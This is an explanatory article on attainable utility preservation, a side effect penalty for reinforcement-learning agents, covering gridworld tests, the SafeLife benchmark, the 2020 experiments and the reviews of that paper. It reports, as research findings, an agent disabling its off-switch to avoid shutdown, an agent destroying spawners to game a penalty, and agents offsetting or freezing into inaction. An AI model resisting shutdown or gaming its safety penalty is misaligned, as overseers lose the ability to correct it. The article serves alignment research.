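# Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife: the 2020 paper "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments"

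## Side effect penalties in small gridworlds and the arrival of SafeLife, 2018 to 2019

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for training an artificial agent to do a task without needlessly changing what else could be done in its surroundings. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to SafeLife, a large test environment built on Conway's Game of Life. Agents trained with AUP did less collateral damage than agents trained without it, and on most tasks they earned about as much reward. Until then, side effect penalties had worked only in gridworlds, toy environments with a few dozen possible situations, and it was unclear whether they would work in larger environments.

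### Rewards and what they leave out

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function instead of programming the agent's behaviour step by step. The agent observes the state of its environment, which includes everything that affects what happens next, and picks an action. The reward function then gives it a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions to increase the total. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher value.

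The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In a small environment, the agent can keep a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Each time it tries an action, it moves the matching entry towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. Value then spreads backwards from the goal. If γ is 0.9 and the final step has an entry of 1, the entry for the step before it approaches 0.9, and the one before that approaches 0.81. This procedure, tabular Q-learning, provably converges on the right values, but only if the agent keeps visiting every pair of state and action.

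Anything the reward function leaves out does not affect the agent's behavior unless it helps or hinders the task. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot. It is easy to reward the robot for assembling widgets, but that reward does not penalize spilling the paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring a worker. They assume a "true" reward function that covers everything the designers care about in the factory, but which the designers cannot write down in full. A side effect is negative when it lowers the value still attainable under that function. Pacing the factory floor wastes a little time, but breaking equipment is worse because the equipment will still be broken after the designers correct the reward.

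Designers who tried to write a penalty for each bad outcome would face a list with no natural end. *Introducing SafeLife*, the post that launched the environment, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which should not step on the cat, rob the local grocer, or crash the stock market to lower the price of beans.

Turner and colleagues call this a version of the frame problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised that problem in 1969 about programs that reason in formal logic. Suppose a program has rules saying that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. It still cannot deduce that a red object, painted blue and then moved into the garden, is blue unless someone also states that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. With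 M actions and N properties, someone would have to write almost M × N such statements. Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem with default rules, under which a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. That solution does not carry over to reward design, because default rules only help a program predict what will change, and the designer of a reward function also needs to know which changes are bad.

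### Relative reachability

A general side effect penalty would discourage an agent from disturbing its environment without anyone having to specify which disturbances matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring disturbance by the options it closes off. They define the reachability of one state from another as γ raised to the number of steps the best route takes (in expectation, if chance plays a part). Reachability is 1 for the agent's current state and 0 for a state it can never reach. The penalty is the average drop in reachability across all states, compared with a baseline state in which the agent had not acted. Their test case is a gridworld with a box in the agent's way. Pushing the box sideways closes off a few options, while pushing it down into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere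 permanently unreachable, so the second push gets a larger penalty. A cruder measure, which considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed the test because it gave both pushes the maximum penalty.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the measure. If the penalty compares the present with the starting state, the agent can reduce it by preventing changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' levels, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry human cannot eat it. If the penalty instead compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break, since it would have broken in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, an idea Krakovna and colleagues took from the AUP work, avoids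 both problems.

These methods were not ready for larger environments. The exact measure needs the reachability of every state from every other, so the computation for a naive estimate grows with the square of the number of states, from 2,500 pairs for fifty states to a billion billion for a billion states. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the exact form was not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggested computing it over a representative sample of states instead.

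### The AUP penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Their penalty tracks how well the agent could pursue a set of other reward functions, and the question of which states it can get to drops out. In the form that the 2020 paper uses, the reward for taking action a in state s is:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

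R(s, a) is the primary reward, the one the designers specified for the task. Each i stands for an auxiliary reward function, which serves only to compute the penalty and which the agent never has as its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on that auxiliary function after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, no-op) is how well it could do after standing still for a step. The bars take the size of the difference and drop its sign. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily the average counts against the primary reward. Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, and a push on a crate moves the first Q-value from 6 to 2 and the second from 3 to 4. The differences are 4 and 1, their average is 2.5, and with λ at 0.1 the push costs 0.25. (The 2019 version adds up the differences and divides by a scaling term, such as the total of the no-op Q-values, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not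 matter.)

The no-op always receives zero penalty, which is convenient in a gridworld but less so elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash at almost any moment. Because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

Because the formula drops the sign, it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalized gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so avoiding an imminent shutdown increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal, compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, as Krakovna and colleagues observed, the same term also penalizes improvements the designers would welcome.

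The method needs no knowledge of the true reward function, so it may seem surprising at first that it works. The proposed explanation is that many goals depend on the same abilities. Wrecking a machine hurts every plan that uses it, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the intended one. The experiments used five small levels, each designed to test for one possible failure. In "Options", the short path to the goal wedges a crate in a corner. In "Damage", it runs into a pacing human. "Correction" has an off-switch that the agent can disable, "Offset" is the level with the vase on the belt, and "Interference" lets the agent block a pallet on its way to someone. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, for at most 20 steps. Each auxiliary function assigned every state a separately drawn random number between 0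 and 1, and the agent learned the Q-functions in tables, mostly by taking random actions.

An ordinary Q-learner with no penalty failed the first three levels. AUP passed all five, but only when it used a perfect model of the level to look nine steps ahead. The version without a model, which is much closer to what anyone could run in a large environment, passed four and failed "Correction". It failed because its penalty compares one action with one no-op, which misses delayed effects. With a single auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and γ at 0.996 as in the experiments, staying on indefinitely is worth 250 and being off is worth 0. Yet the penalty for disabling the switch on the first step is only 1, because an agent that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second.

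The default was thirty auxiliary functions, but about five were enough in "Options". If an agent's abilities to pursue different goals were uncorrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random functions before finding one that resembled "leave the crate alone". The result is therefore decent evidence that these abilities are correlated, as the authors argued, at least in a world that small. The penalty weight λ had to be set with some care. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to do anything else, so under the 2019 scaling the net reward for success was 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

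Relative reachability passed three of the five levels, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and absolute differences. AUP's main advantage was that it needed less computation, with a handful of Q-functions in place of a calculation for every pair of states. Researchers disputed how much the toy results meant. In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, an August 2019 survey, Barnett (2019) was unsure that the gridworld tests were significant and described the debate as informal and scattered across forum comments. The survey also quoted the researcher Rohin Shah, who doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. Shah thought it hard for any measure to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still leave the agent some work it could do.

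### SafeLife

Four months later, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, an environment in which side effects arise from its dynamics, so designers don't have to place them by hand. It runs on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours (out of eight) comes alive, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and the rest stay as they are. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and others fall apart or spread chaotically when a single cell changes.

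In SafeLife, an agent on this grid can move one square in any of four directions, create or destroy an adjacent living cell, or do nothing. In "append" tasks, it earns three points for each living cell it adds to a marked blue area. In "prune" tasks, it earns one point for each red cell it removes. It loses these points if the work is undone. It earns another point for leaving through the level's exit, which in the benchmark levels opens only when half the task is complete. Around and between these targets are green patterns, which are often fragile and earn the agent no points. Some levels also contain spawners, cells that keep producing new yellow life at random. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a layout.

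The side effect score compares two runs of the same level, one in which the agent plays its episode and one that lasts the same number of steps without the agent. Both runs then continue for 1,000 more steps, and the score uses the average density of green cells at each location over those steps. The averaging gives disturbed patterns time to settle, a point that *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), a later paper using the same metric, also stresses. The distance between the two averages is an earth-mover distance, roughly the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. By Wainwright and Eckersley's formula, a green cell adds about 0.2 if it shifts by one square, about 0.76 if it shifts by five, and 1 if it disappears. An agent that has no effect on the green patterns scores zero, the best possible score.

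Under SafeLife's rules, researchers may use the side effect score to test agents but not to train them, and a training penalty must not single out cells by colour. An agent trained directly to spare green cells could score well on this test without learning anything about side effects in general.

Their own baseline penalty met that condition and was deliberately simple. The state-change penalty subtracts λ from the agent's reward for every cell that changes from its starting value, whatever the colour, and adds it back if the cell returns to that value. They trained agents with and without the penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran them on 100 fixed levels per task. In the figures below, performance and side effects are fractions of the maximum possible in each level. The exception is performance in navigation, where the agent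 only has to find the exit, so performance is the share of runs in which it did.

| Task | Penalty weight λ | Performance | Green side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static board (append-still) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, static board (prune-still) | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Create patterns, with spawners (append-spawn) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
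| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Navigate to the exit | 0 | 64.0% | 0.62 |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |

The penalty worked fairly well on static boards. At a weight of 1.0, it reduced green side effects in append-still by 40%, but performance fell by an eighth and the agent took 50% longer to finish. Nothing moves on a static board unless the agent moves it, so the agent causes nearly every change from the starting state. The exact numbers are uncertain because each row for the static tasks describes a single trained agent, and results varied widely between levels.

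Agents trained with the penalty did badly on boards with spawners, which change the board even when the agent does nothing. In append-spawn, a penalty weight of 1.5 cut performance to 0.03. Side effects were low, but the agent had almost stopped working. In the removal task with spawners, a weight of only 0.5 raised the disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent had learned to destroy the spawners before they could change anything. This is the sushi problem on a larger board, because a penalty measured from the starting state rewards the agent for preventing changes that it would not have caused. In navigation, even a weight of 0.1 cut completion from 64.0% to 6.7% and made the agents no safer. Partnership on AI attributed this to noise from the penalty drowning out a reward that the agent rarely saw. The same post said that a safety penalty will necessarily reduce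 performance unless the task is already well aligned with safety.

A better penalty would have to separate the agent's effects from everything else that happens in the environment. The two candidates from the gridworlds, relative reachability and AUP, could not be applied to SafeLife unchanged. SafeLife has billions of states, and *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) still described it as far too large for the solvers that compute exact Q-values in gridworlds. Randomness is a further problem for relative reachability, because on a board with spawners the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Wainwright and Eckersley called both methods promising, but wrote that they needed further research before anyone could apply them to environments with large, dynamic state spaces.

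## How the 2020 paper made the penalty learnable

In the gridworlds, an auxiliary reward function was a list of random numbers, one for each state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, trained the agent for 6,000 episodes, or up to 120,000 steps. Each table of Q-values had only a few hundred entries, so the agent could update most of them many times.

A table with one entry for each state and action cannot work with SafeLife's billions of states. The agent has nine actions, counting each direction separately, so even one billion states would need nine billion entries. An agent that trains for five million steps could update at most one entry in 1,800.

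The usual remedy is to replace the table with a neural network, which estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from similar states in its training data. But uniformly random rewards have no pattern to learn. Two screens that differ by one cell would have unrelated rewards, and the best state in the level could be any of the billions. The network would need an enormous amount of experience to learn the Q-function. In their response to the paper's NeurIPS reviewers, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli wrote that learning Q-functions for such rewards was not "remotely viable". They thought the same of relative reachability. They knew of a team trying to train agents to preserve reachability in SafeLife, and even a simplified pattern-building task had proved far too hard.

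### A reward from a compressed screen

"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" creates an auxiliary reward by compressing the game screen to a single number. This reward is still arbitrary, because nobody designed it to protect green cells, but it is regular enough for a network to learn.

For the first 100,000 steps, the agent chose its actions uniformly at random. It split these steps equally among the levels in its curriculum, the set of randomly generated levels it trained on, or 12,500 steps in each of the default eight levels. Each step produced a 350-by-350-pixel image of the game with three colour values per pixel, or 367,500 numbers. Turner and colleagues shrank the images by averaging neighbouring pixels and converted them to greyscale.

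They then used the images to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each image to a few numbers, here only one, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt image resemble the original, so the encoder learns to keep the information that helps most with rebuilding. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a small range of likely values instead of an exact point, which tends to give similar images similar numbers. This one was a "continuous Bernoulli" version, whose statistical model suits pixels that can take any brightness between black and white. Training took 50 or 100 passes through the images (the paper gives both figures).

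They then discarded the decoder and used the encoder's output as the auxiliary reward. An agent pursuing this reward would try to reach screens that the encoder maps to high numbers. In some runs the encoder produced up to 64 numbers, and the auxiliary reward was a sum of these with random weights between 0 and 1.

In the published reviews of the paper, Reviewer 5 asked why the reward should come from an autoencoder. Turner and colleagues replied that the encoder gave the reward enough structure for a network to learn the Q-function quickly. This explains why the Q-function was learnable, but not why preserving the encoder's number should protect green cells. Nobody chose what the number would measure, and the paper lists as an open question why a one-number summary gives a learnable reward.

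At Reviewer 1's suggestion, the authors also tried using the primary reward as the auxiliary reward, which needs no encoder. The resulting agent earned about as much reward as the PPO agent and caused about as many side effects, because changes in its ability to earn the primary reward did not correlate with damage to the green patterns.

### Training the Q-function and then the agent

In the gridworlds, the agent had learned the auxiliary Q-functions and the task at the same time. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues separated the two.

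For the next million steps, the authors trained a temporary agent to maximize the encoder's number. PPO normally trains a policy, which picks the actions, alongside a value function, which estimates the future reward from the current state. The authors changed the value function into a Q-function, so that the network estimated the future reward separately for each action. They trained the temporary agent only to get these estimates. After a million steps of training, the estimates only approximate the Q-values under optimal play that the AUP formula calls for.

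The authors then froze the Q-network and trained a new PPO agent on the AUP reward for the remaining 3.9 million steps. At each step, the training program computed the penalty from the frozen network's Q-values for the chosen action and the no-op. The agent never received the encoder's output as a reward.

During this phase, λ rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1, reaching only about 0.026 after a million steps. The slow start matters because the no-op always has zero penalty. If the penalty is heavy before the agent has learned to earn much reward, standing still scores higher than anything it has tried, and once it stands still, it no longer comes across the rewards it could learn from. With a low λ, the agent first learns the task almost as if there were no penalty, then has time to find ways of earning the same reward with less disturbance. Wainwright and Eckersley had also raised their state-change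 penalty gradually, but their agents still tended towards inaction when its final value was too high.

The authors also built a simpler variant, called random projection, without an autoencoder. At the start of training, they drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for each value in the shrunken screen, and the auxiliary reward was the weighted sum. Because all the weights are positive, the sum tends to rise with the overall brightness of the screen. This variant skipped the 100,000 steps of image collection but trained its Q-function for the same million steps.

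This variant differed from the AUP agent in penalty weight as well as in the source of its auxiliary reward, so comparing the two doesn't show exactly how much the encoder contributes. The paper's list of settings gives the variant a λ of 0.001, a hundredth of the AUP agent's final weight. The smaller weight may have been sensible, since a sum over a whole screen can be much larger than an encoder's output.

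### How large the penalty can get

The final paper includes one theoretical result about the penalty, Proposition 1. It concerns the optimal value V(s) of a reward function, meaning the total discounted reward available from state s to an agent that acts optimally. Suppose the agent can get from state s to state s′, and from s′ back to s, with certainty and within k steps each way. Then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1:

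|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

The proof uses the fact that an agent in s can always walk to s′ and continue from there. At worst, it earns nothing during the k steps of the walk, and the delay multiplies the value of s′ by γ^k. The agent therefore loses at most a fraction 1 − γ^k of the value of s′. No state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), the value of earning a reward of 1 at every step forever. The same argument applies with s and s′ swapped.

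To get from this to the penalty, take s as the state that follows the agent's action and s′ as the state that follows the no-op. Both states lie one step in the future, so the gap between the two Q-values is γ times the gap between the two state values. (The auxiliary reward for the current screen is the same in both cases and cancels out.) The penalty is therefore at most λ × γ × (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ). The authors used a γ of 0.97, which gives these upper limits:

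| Steps needed to undo the difference (k) | Largest gap in state value | Largest penalty at λ = 0.001 | Largest penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 0.008 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 0.019 | 1.94 |
| No way back | 33.3 | 0.032 | 3.23 |

A step to the right has k = 1 if nothing else on the board changes, because the agent can step back. Pushing a crate in open space is closer to k = 10, since the agent has to walk round the crate, push it back and return to where it stood. In SafeLife 1.0, a new living cell in a goal area earns 3 points. At the final λ, the penalty for an ordinary step is at most about a thirtieth of that, while the penalty for an irreversible action could be slightly more than 3 points. At the start of the third phase, even the largest possible penalty is 0.03, so the agent can learn the task first.

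These figures are illustrative because they assume that the encoder's output lies between 0 and 1, which isn't guaranteed. If it ranged from −2 to 2, every limit in the table would be four times higher, and an ordinary step could carry a penalty of 0.39. The SafeLife version of AUP omits the 2019 version's scaling term, which corrected for this, so a λ of 0.1 could produce a mild penalty with one encoder and a severe one with another. The proposition also assumes exact Q-values, so it doesn't limit penalties caused by the network's errors.

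The condition that the agent can return to a state with certainty is also hard to meet. It rarely holds on a board with spawners, where states almost never repeat. In such cases the proposition gives only the general upper bound in the last row.

More importantly, the proposition sets a maximum penalty for reversible actions but no minimum for irreversible ones. Turner and colleagues cited this result when they wrote that AUP "theoretically applies penalty in proportion to irreversibility", but it supports only the part of that claim about reversible actions. An agent could permanently destroy a green pattern and incur no penalty if this didn't change its ability to increase the encoder's output. Whether such damage is penalized depends on the encoder and the level, and can only be determined by experiment.

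The version that the authors first submitted did have a theorem that set a minimum for the penalty, based on the change in the agent's "power", defined as its optimal value averaged over a distribution of reward functions. An average of absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute change in the average. In the earlier example of the pushed crate, one Q-value fell by 4 and the other rose by 1, so the average absolute change was 2.5, but the average value fell by only 1.5. So if an action greatly reduces the agent's power, the penalty must be large, provided the designers average over enough auxiliary functions.

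The reviewers doubted that the theorem explained much. Reviewer 3 pointed out that it did not show why the minimum should be a large number, and Reviewer 1 did not understand its purpose. The theorem also did not match the experiments, which used a single auxiliary function and so had nothing to average. To connect the two, the authors hypothesized that an action that reduces power usually also reduces the optimal value of any one reward function, but they did not prove this. The meta-reviewer relayed a suggestion to drop the theory section and use the space for details of the experiments, and the final version omits the theorem.

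### What the method needs

AUP needs a no-op that is a reasonable standard of comparison. SafeLife provides one, since the board develops on its own when the agent does nothing. AUP also needs a long period of random exploration to train the encoder. Reviewer 3 doubted that either would be available in more realistic environments, where there may be no obvious way to do nothing and acting at random for so long may be impractical. The authors acknowledged in the final paper that some environments lack a no-op and that training the auxiliary networks separately may take a lot of resources.

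The side effect also has to show up in the auxiliary Q-values. The paper mentions effects that happen far from the agent, which may barely change what the agent can achieve. Delayed effects are a similar problem. With γ at 0.97, a change in the encoder's output 100 steps from now counts for about 5% of an immediate one, so a disturbance that spreads slowly across the board may add little to the penalty when it starts. A higher γ would make the penalty more sensitive to delayed effects, but it would also make the task harder to learn. Wainwright and Eckersley had settled on 0.97 because SafeLife takes points back when a finished pattern breaks. With a higher γ, expected losses tended to cancel out expected gains, while with a lower one, agents guarded what they had just built and got stuck.

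None of this prevents damage during training. The agent faces no side effect penalty for the first 1.1 million steps, 22% of the total, and the penalty stays very small for a good while after that. This does not matter in SafeLife, because the program can generate the level again. But a factory robot that spent its first weeks moving at random could break the equipment that the penalty was meant to protect. Reviewer 1 noted that the authors were clear about this limitation but wanted them to discuss how serious it was. One way around it would be to train the agent in simulation and then transfer it to a real machine. The authors named robotics tasks where this is possible as a likely use.

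AUP took moderately more computing time than PPO. One trial took 8 GPU-hours for the AUP agent, 7.5 for the random-projection variant and 6 for the PPO agent, although all three trained for the same number of steps. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference to preprocessing, because the auxiliary rewards required images of the game, while the rest of the training used SafeLife's internal description of the board. They suggested two ways to streamline the method. An algorithm that can learn from another agent's actions could train the Q-function and the AUP agent at the same time. And since the penalty depends only on the difference between the Q-values of an action and the no-op, a network could learn that difference directly.

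## The 2020 experiments and the reviewers' questions

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. In append-still-easy, the agent builds patterns on a static board. Append-still is the same task with more green cells in the way, and append-spawn adds spawners. In prune-still-easy, the agent removes red cells from a static board. At each step the agent sees a 25-by-25-cell window centred on itself. Cells next to the agent cannot come alive or die on their own, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

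### The design

The experiments compared five agents. Two trained on the primary reward alone, one with PPO and the other with a deep Q-network (DQN), an older algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The other three used PPO with a penalty: AUP, the random-projection variant of AUP, and Wainwright and Eckersley's state-change penalty.

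For each task, the authors generated four curricula of eight levels. They used several levels because PPO seemed unable to learn from one level at a time. They trained each agent with five random seeds on three of the curricula and three seeds on the fourth, for 18 runs per task. DQN had only 15 because they did not train it on the fourth curriculum. Most runs lasted five million steps. Append-still needed an extra million, and in append-spawn the agents trained on append-still-easy levels for two million steps before they encountered any spawners. Training the encoder and the Q-function counted towards the total, so the AUP agent had 1.1 million fewer steps than the PPO agent to learn the task.

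"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" tuned its settings only on append-still-easy and used them for all four tasks, so the results on the other three do not come from tuning to those tasks. However, it evaluated the agents on the levels they had trained on, so the main comparison can't show whether an AUP agent would avoid side effects on a level it had never seen.

Side effect scores in these experiments are raw distances, not fractions of a maximum. As a rule of thumb, disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 points.

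### Results on the four tasks

Percentages in this table are relative to the PPO agent on the same task.

| Task | AUP: reward | AUP: side effects | State-change penalty | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | Higher from step 2.8 million | 27.8% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP | Same reward as the state-change penalty, side effects like DQN's |
| Prune-still-easy | About equal | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward | Like PPO on both |
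| Append-still | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward | Slightly worse than AUP on both |
| Append-spawn | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward | Same reward as AUP, 52% of the side effects |

The most impressive result is on append-spawn, the only boards that change by themselves. The AUP agent did more of the task than the PPO agent, took 67% as long and disturbed less than half as many green cells. The append-still result is weaker evidence because the AUP agent took about 780 steps per episode, against 472 for the PPO agent, and still earned less reward. Some of the reduction in side effects there may come from doing less of the task.

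DQN learned slowly on append-still-easy but eventually earned more than AUP. On append-spawn, DQN did very badly. The paper is inconsistent about how the random-projection variant did on that task. One sentence describes both the variant and DQN as doing "extremely poorly", but the figures in the same paragraph match the table, and the discussion section repeats that the variant worked well there. That sentence is probably left over from the June 2020 version, in which the variant failed to learn the task.

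The state-change penalty prevented side effects well on all three static tasks, where only the agent changes anything. It also penalizes harmless changes, such as moving a crate out of the way, which may be why the agent trained with it consistently earned less reward than the AUP agent. It failed on append-spawn, as it had in 2019, because it also counts changes that the spawners cause. AUP has less of this problem because both Q-values in its penalty start from the same screen. Yellow cells that would have appeared anyway affect both estimates about equally, so their effects mostly cancel out.

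It is less clear why AUP achieved so little on prune-still-easy. In a post about the paper, Turner and colleagues listed this as an open question, since append-spawn seems much harder. The reason may be that the red cells sit among the green ones, so an agent can hardly remove the red cells without disturbing the green. However, the state-change agent avoided much of this damage while giving up some reward.

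These averages hide a lot of variation. "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" plots each curriculum separately and concludes that AUP's performance was sensitive to which levels were generated. The results for each task rest on 32 levels, in four curricula of eight. Extra seeds do not help much, because five agents trained on the same eight levels provide evidence only about those levels.

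### The parameter sweep

The authors also varied AUP's settings on append-still-easy, one or two at a time. For each combination, they trained agents from five seeds on each of three curricula and averaged the last 100 episodes. At the default settings, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward (30.9 against 31.4) and caused 52% as many side effects (2.19 against 4.25). By the rule of thumb, the PPO agent disturbed about one green pattern per episode and the AUP agent about one every two episodes.

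The main comparison used the same method on the same task, and there AUP had only 27.8% of PPO's side effects. The two figures come from different sets of runs, 18 in the comparison and 15 in the sweep. They differ by almost a factor of two, which is a good indication of how uncertain each one is.

The next table shows what happened as the number of training levels grew. Each cell gives the side effect score, then the reward.

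| Levels in the curriculum | PPO | AUP, encoder with 1 output | AUP, encoder with 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 / 31.4 | 2.19 / 30.9 | 2.91 / 35.4 |
| 16 | 4.45 / 31.6 | 2.89 / 25.3 | 4.25 / 28.1 |
| 32 | 4.12 / 33.5 | 3.01 / 25.5 | 3.93 / 29.3 |
| A new level every episode | 5.04 / 32.1 | 3.93 / 26.1 | 3.95 / 32.0 |

AUP's advantage shrank as the number of levels increased. With a new level every episode, the default encoder reduced side effects by 22% and reward by 19%. An encoder with 16 outputs reduced side effects by the same amount without reducing reward. This setting is the most useful for judging whether the method generalises, because an agent that never sees a level twice cannot memorise it. The results suggest a real but modest effect, though identifying the 16-output encoder required trying four sizes.

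Turner and colleagues wrote that AUP "robustly" beat PPO on side effects because even with its worst encoder size, AUP had a lower side-effect score than PPO at every number of levels. That is accurate, but with 32 levels AUP's score with its worst encoder size was 4.05 and PPO's was 4.12, a difference far too small to mean much.

The results depended heavily on the penalty weight λ, whose final value is 0.1 by default. Raising it to 0.5 cut the side effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but also cut reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At 1, reward was 3.2. At 5, both numbers were zero because the agent had stopped moving. The authors tried no values between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is unclear how quickly performance drops off just above the default.

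### Why one auxiliary reward was enough

In the 2019 gridworld "Options", AUP needed about five auxiliary reward functions to work well. SafeLife is far larger, but one was enough, and adding more made things worse. Results with two were close to the default, but with four, reward fell to 9.6 and side effects rose to 3.77. With eight, the agent earned almost no reward (0.2) and still had a side effect score of 1.27.

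The authors' explanation is that optimal values are heavily correlated across reward functions. If destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to reach, it will probably make any one goal harder to reach, so measuring one goal is enough to detect the damage. They pointed to earlier work by Tom Schaul and colleagues, who trained one network to estimate values for many goals at once. That would be difficult if those values had nothing in common.

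The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments did not measure the correlations. The random-projection variant offers some support, since its completely different arbitrary reward also reduced side effects on append-spawn. But the same variant did not reduce them on prune-still-easy, possibly because its λ was much lower, and using the primary reward as the auxiliary reward did not protect green patterns. So the correlation can't hold for every reward function, and nobody knows what the encoder's output reflects that the primary reward doesn't. A reader of the forum post by Turner and colleagues suggested that the encoder would overlook small but important changes. The reply was that smaller changes are generally harder to detect, but that it was hard to say more without knowing what the autoencoder was doing.

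The runs with several auxiliary rewards do not settle the question either, because they used the default encoder, which has one output. As the paper describes the method, every auxiliary reward would then be that same output, possibly multiplied by a different constant. Going from one to eight auxiliary rewards would add seven Q-networks but no new goals, so these runs reveal little about whether more varied goals would help. The similarity of the rewards also makes the collapse in reward harder to explain, since averaging over near-copies should have changed little. The collapse surprised the authors, who thought explaining it would require a better understanding of what the Q-networks had learned.

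### Whether the penalty sped up learning

On append-still-easy, the PPO agent took two million steps to converge. The AUP agent started on the task at step 1.1 million, matched PPO by step 2.5 million and passed it by step 2.8 million. It therefore needed only 1.4 million steps on the task to catch up, which is odd for an agent that is penalized for much of what it does.

Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty might act as a shaping reward, an extra reward that steers an agent towards good behaviour before it has earned much from the task. Designers normally need to understand a task to write a useful shaping reward, so it would be remarkable if an arbitrary one worked.

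The main evidence is the faster learning and AUP's higher reward on append-spawn. But AUP earned less than PPO on append-still, and in the sweep only two of the 16 combinations of encoder size and curriculum size earned more than PPO, both with eight levels. The faster learning may have a simpler explanation. AUP never penalizes doing nothing, so it discourages pointless actions, and an agent that wastes fewer steps may learn faster whatever the auxiliary reward is. Training an agent with a small fixed penalty for every action other than the no-op would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper has no such condition.

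### The reviews and the revision

Five NeurIPS reviewers assessed the June version of the paper by Turner and colleagues. Reviewer 1, the most enthusiastic, called the work ground-breaking but thought it should count only as a "proof of concept" that AUP can scale, not as a thorough evaluation of AUP and its competitors. That is a fair description of the evidence, and the other objections help explain why.

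Reviewer 1 considered it crucial to know whether the agents were evaluated on new levels. The authors confirmed that they were not and stated this in the final paper, which has no test on held-out levels. By contrast, the public benchmark shows agents each training level only once and then tests them ten times on each of 100 fixed test levels, according to its guide, Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*. Reviewer 1 also asked whether longer training would lead the agent to overfit its single auxiliary reward and cause more damage. The authors extended training from 5 to 15 million steps for three seeds. Side effects fell by 24% on append-still-easy, 53% on append-still and 12% on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% on append-spawn. These results are mostly reassuring, although three seeds are too few to tell whether the increase on append-spawn was real.

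Reviewer 4 pointed out that the agents' learning curves overlapped heavily, and asked what a given percentage reduction in side effects meant in practice. The authors explained that halving the side effect score means disturbing roughly half as many green cells. For the final version they ran many more seeds and smoothed the curves, but they reported no significance tests.

Two reviewers wanted more comparisons. The authors added DQN, which is a different learning algorithm, not a rival side effect penalty. They left out relative reachability because they considered it infeasible in SafeLife. They also left out the constrained training methods that Reviewer 5 proposed, which keep an agent within limits that its designers specify, because they argued that specifying every limit is as hard as listing every side effect. As a result, the paper compares AUP with only one other side effect penalty,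 which is crude.

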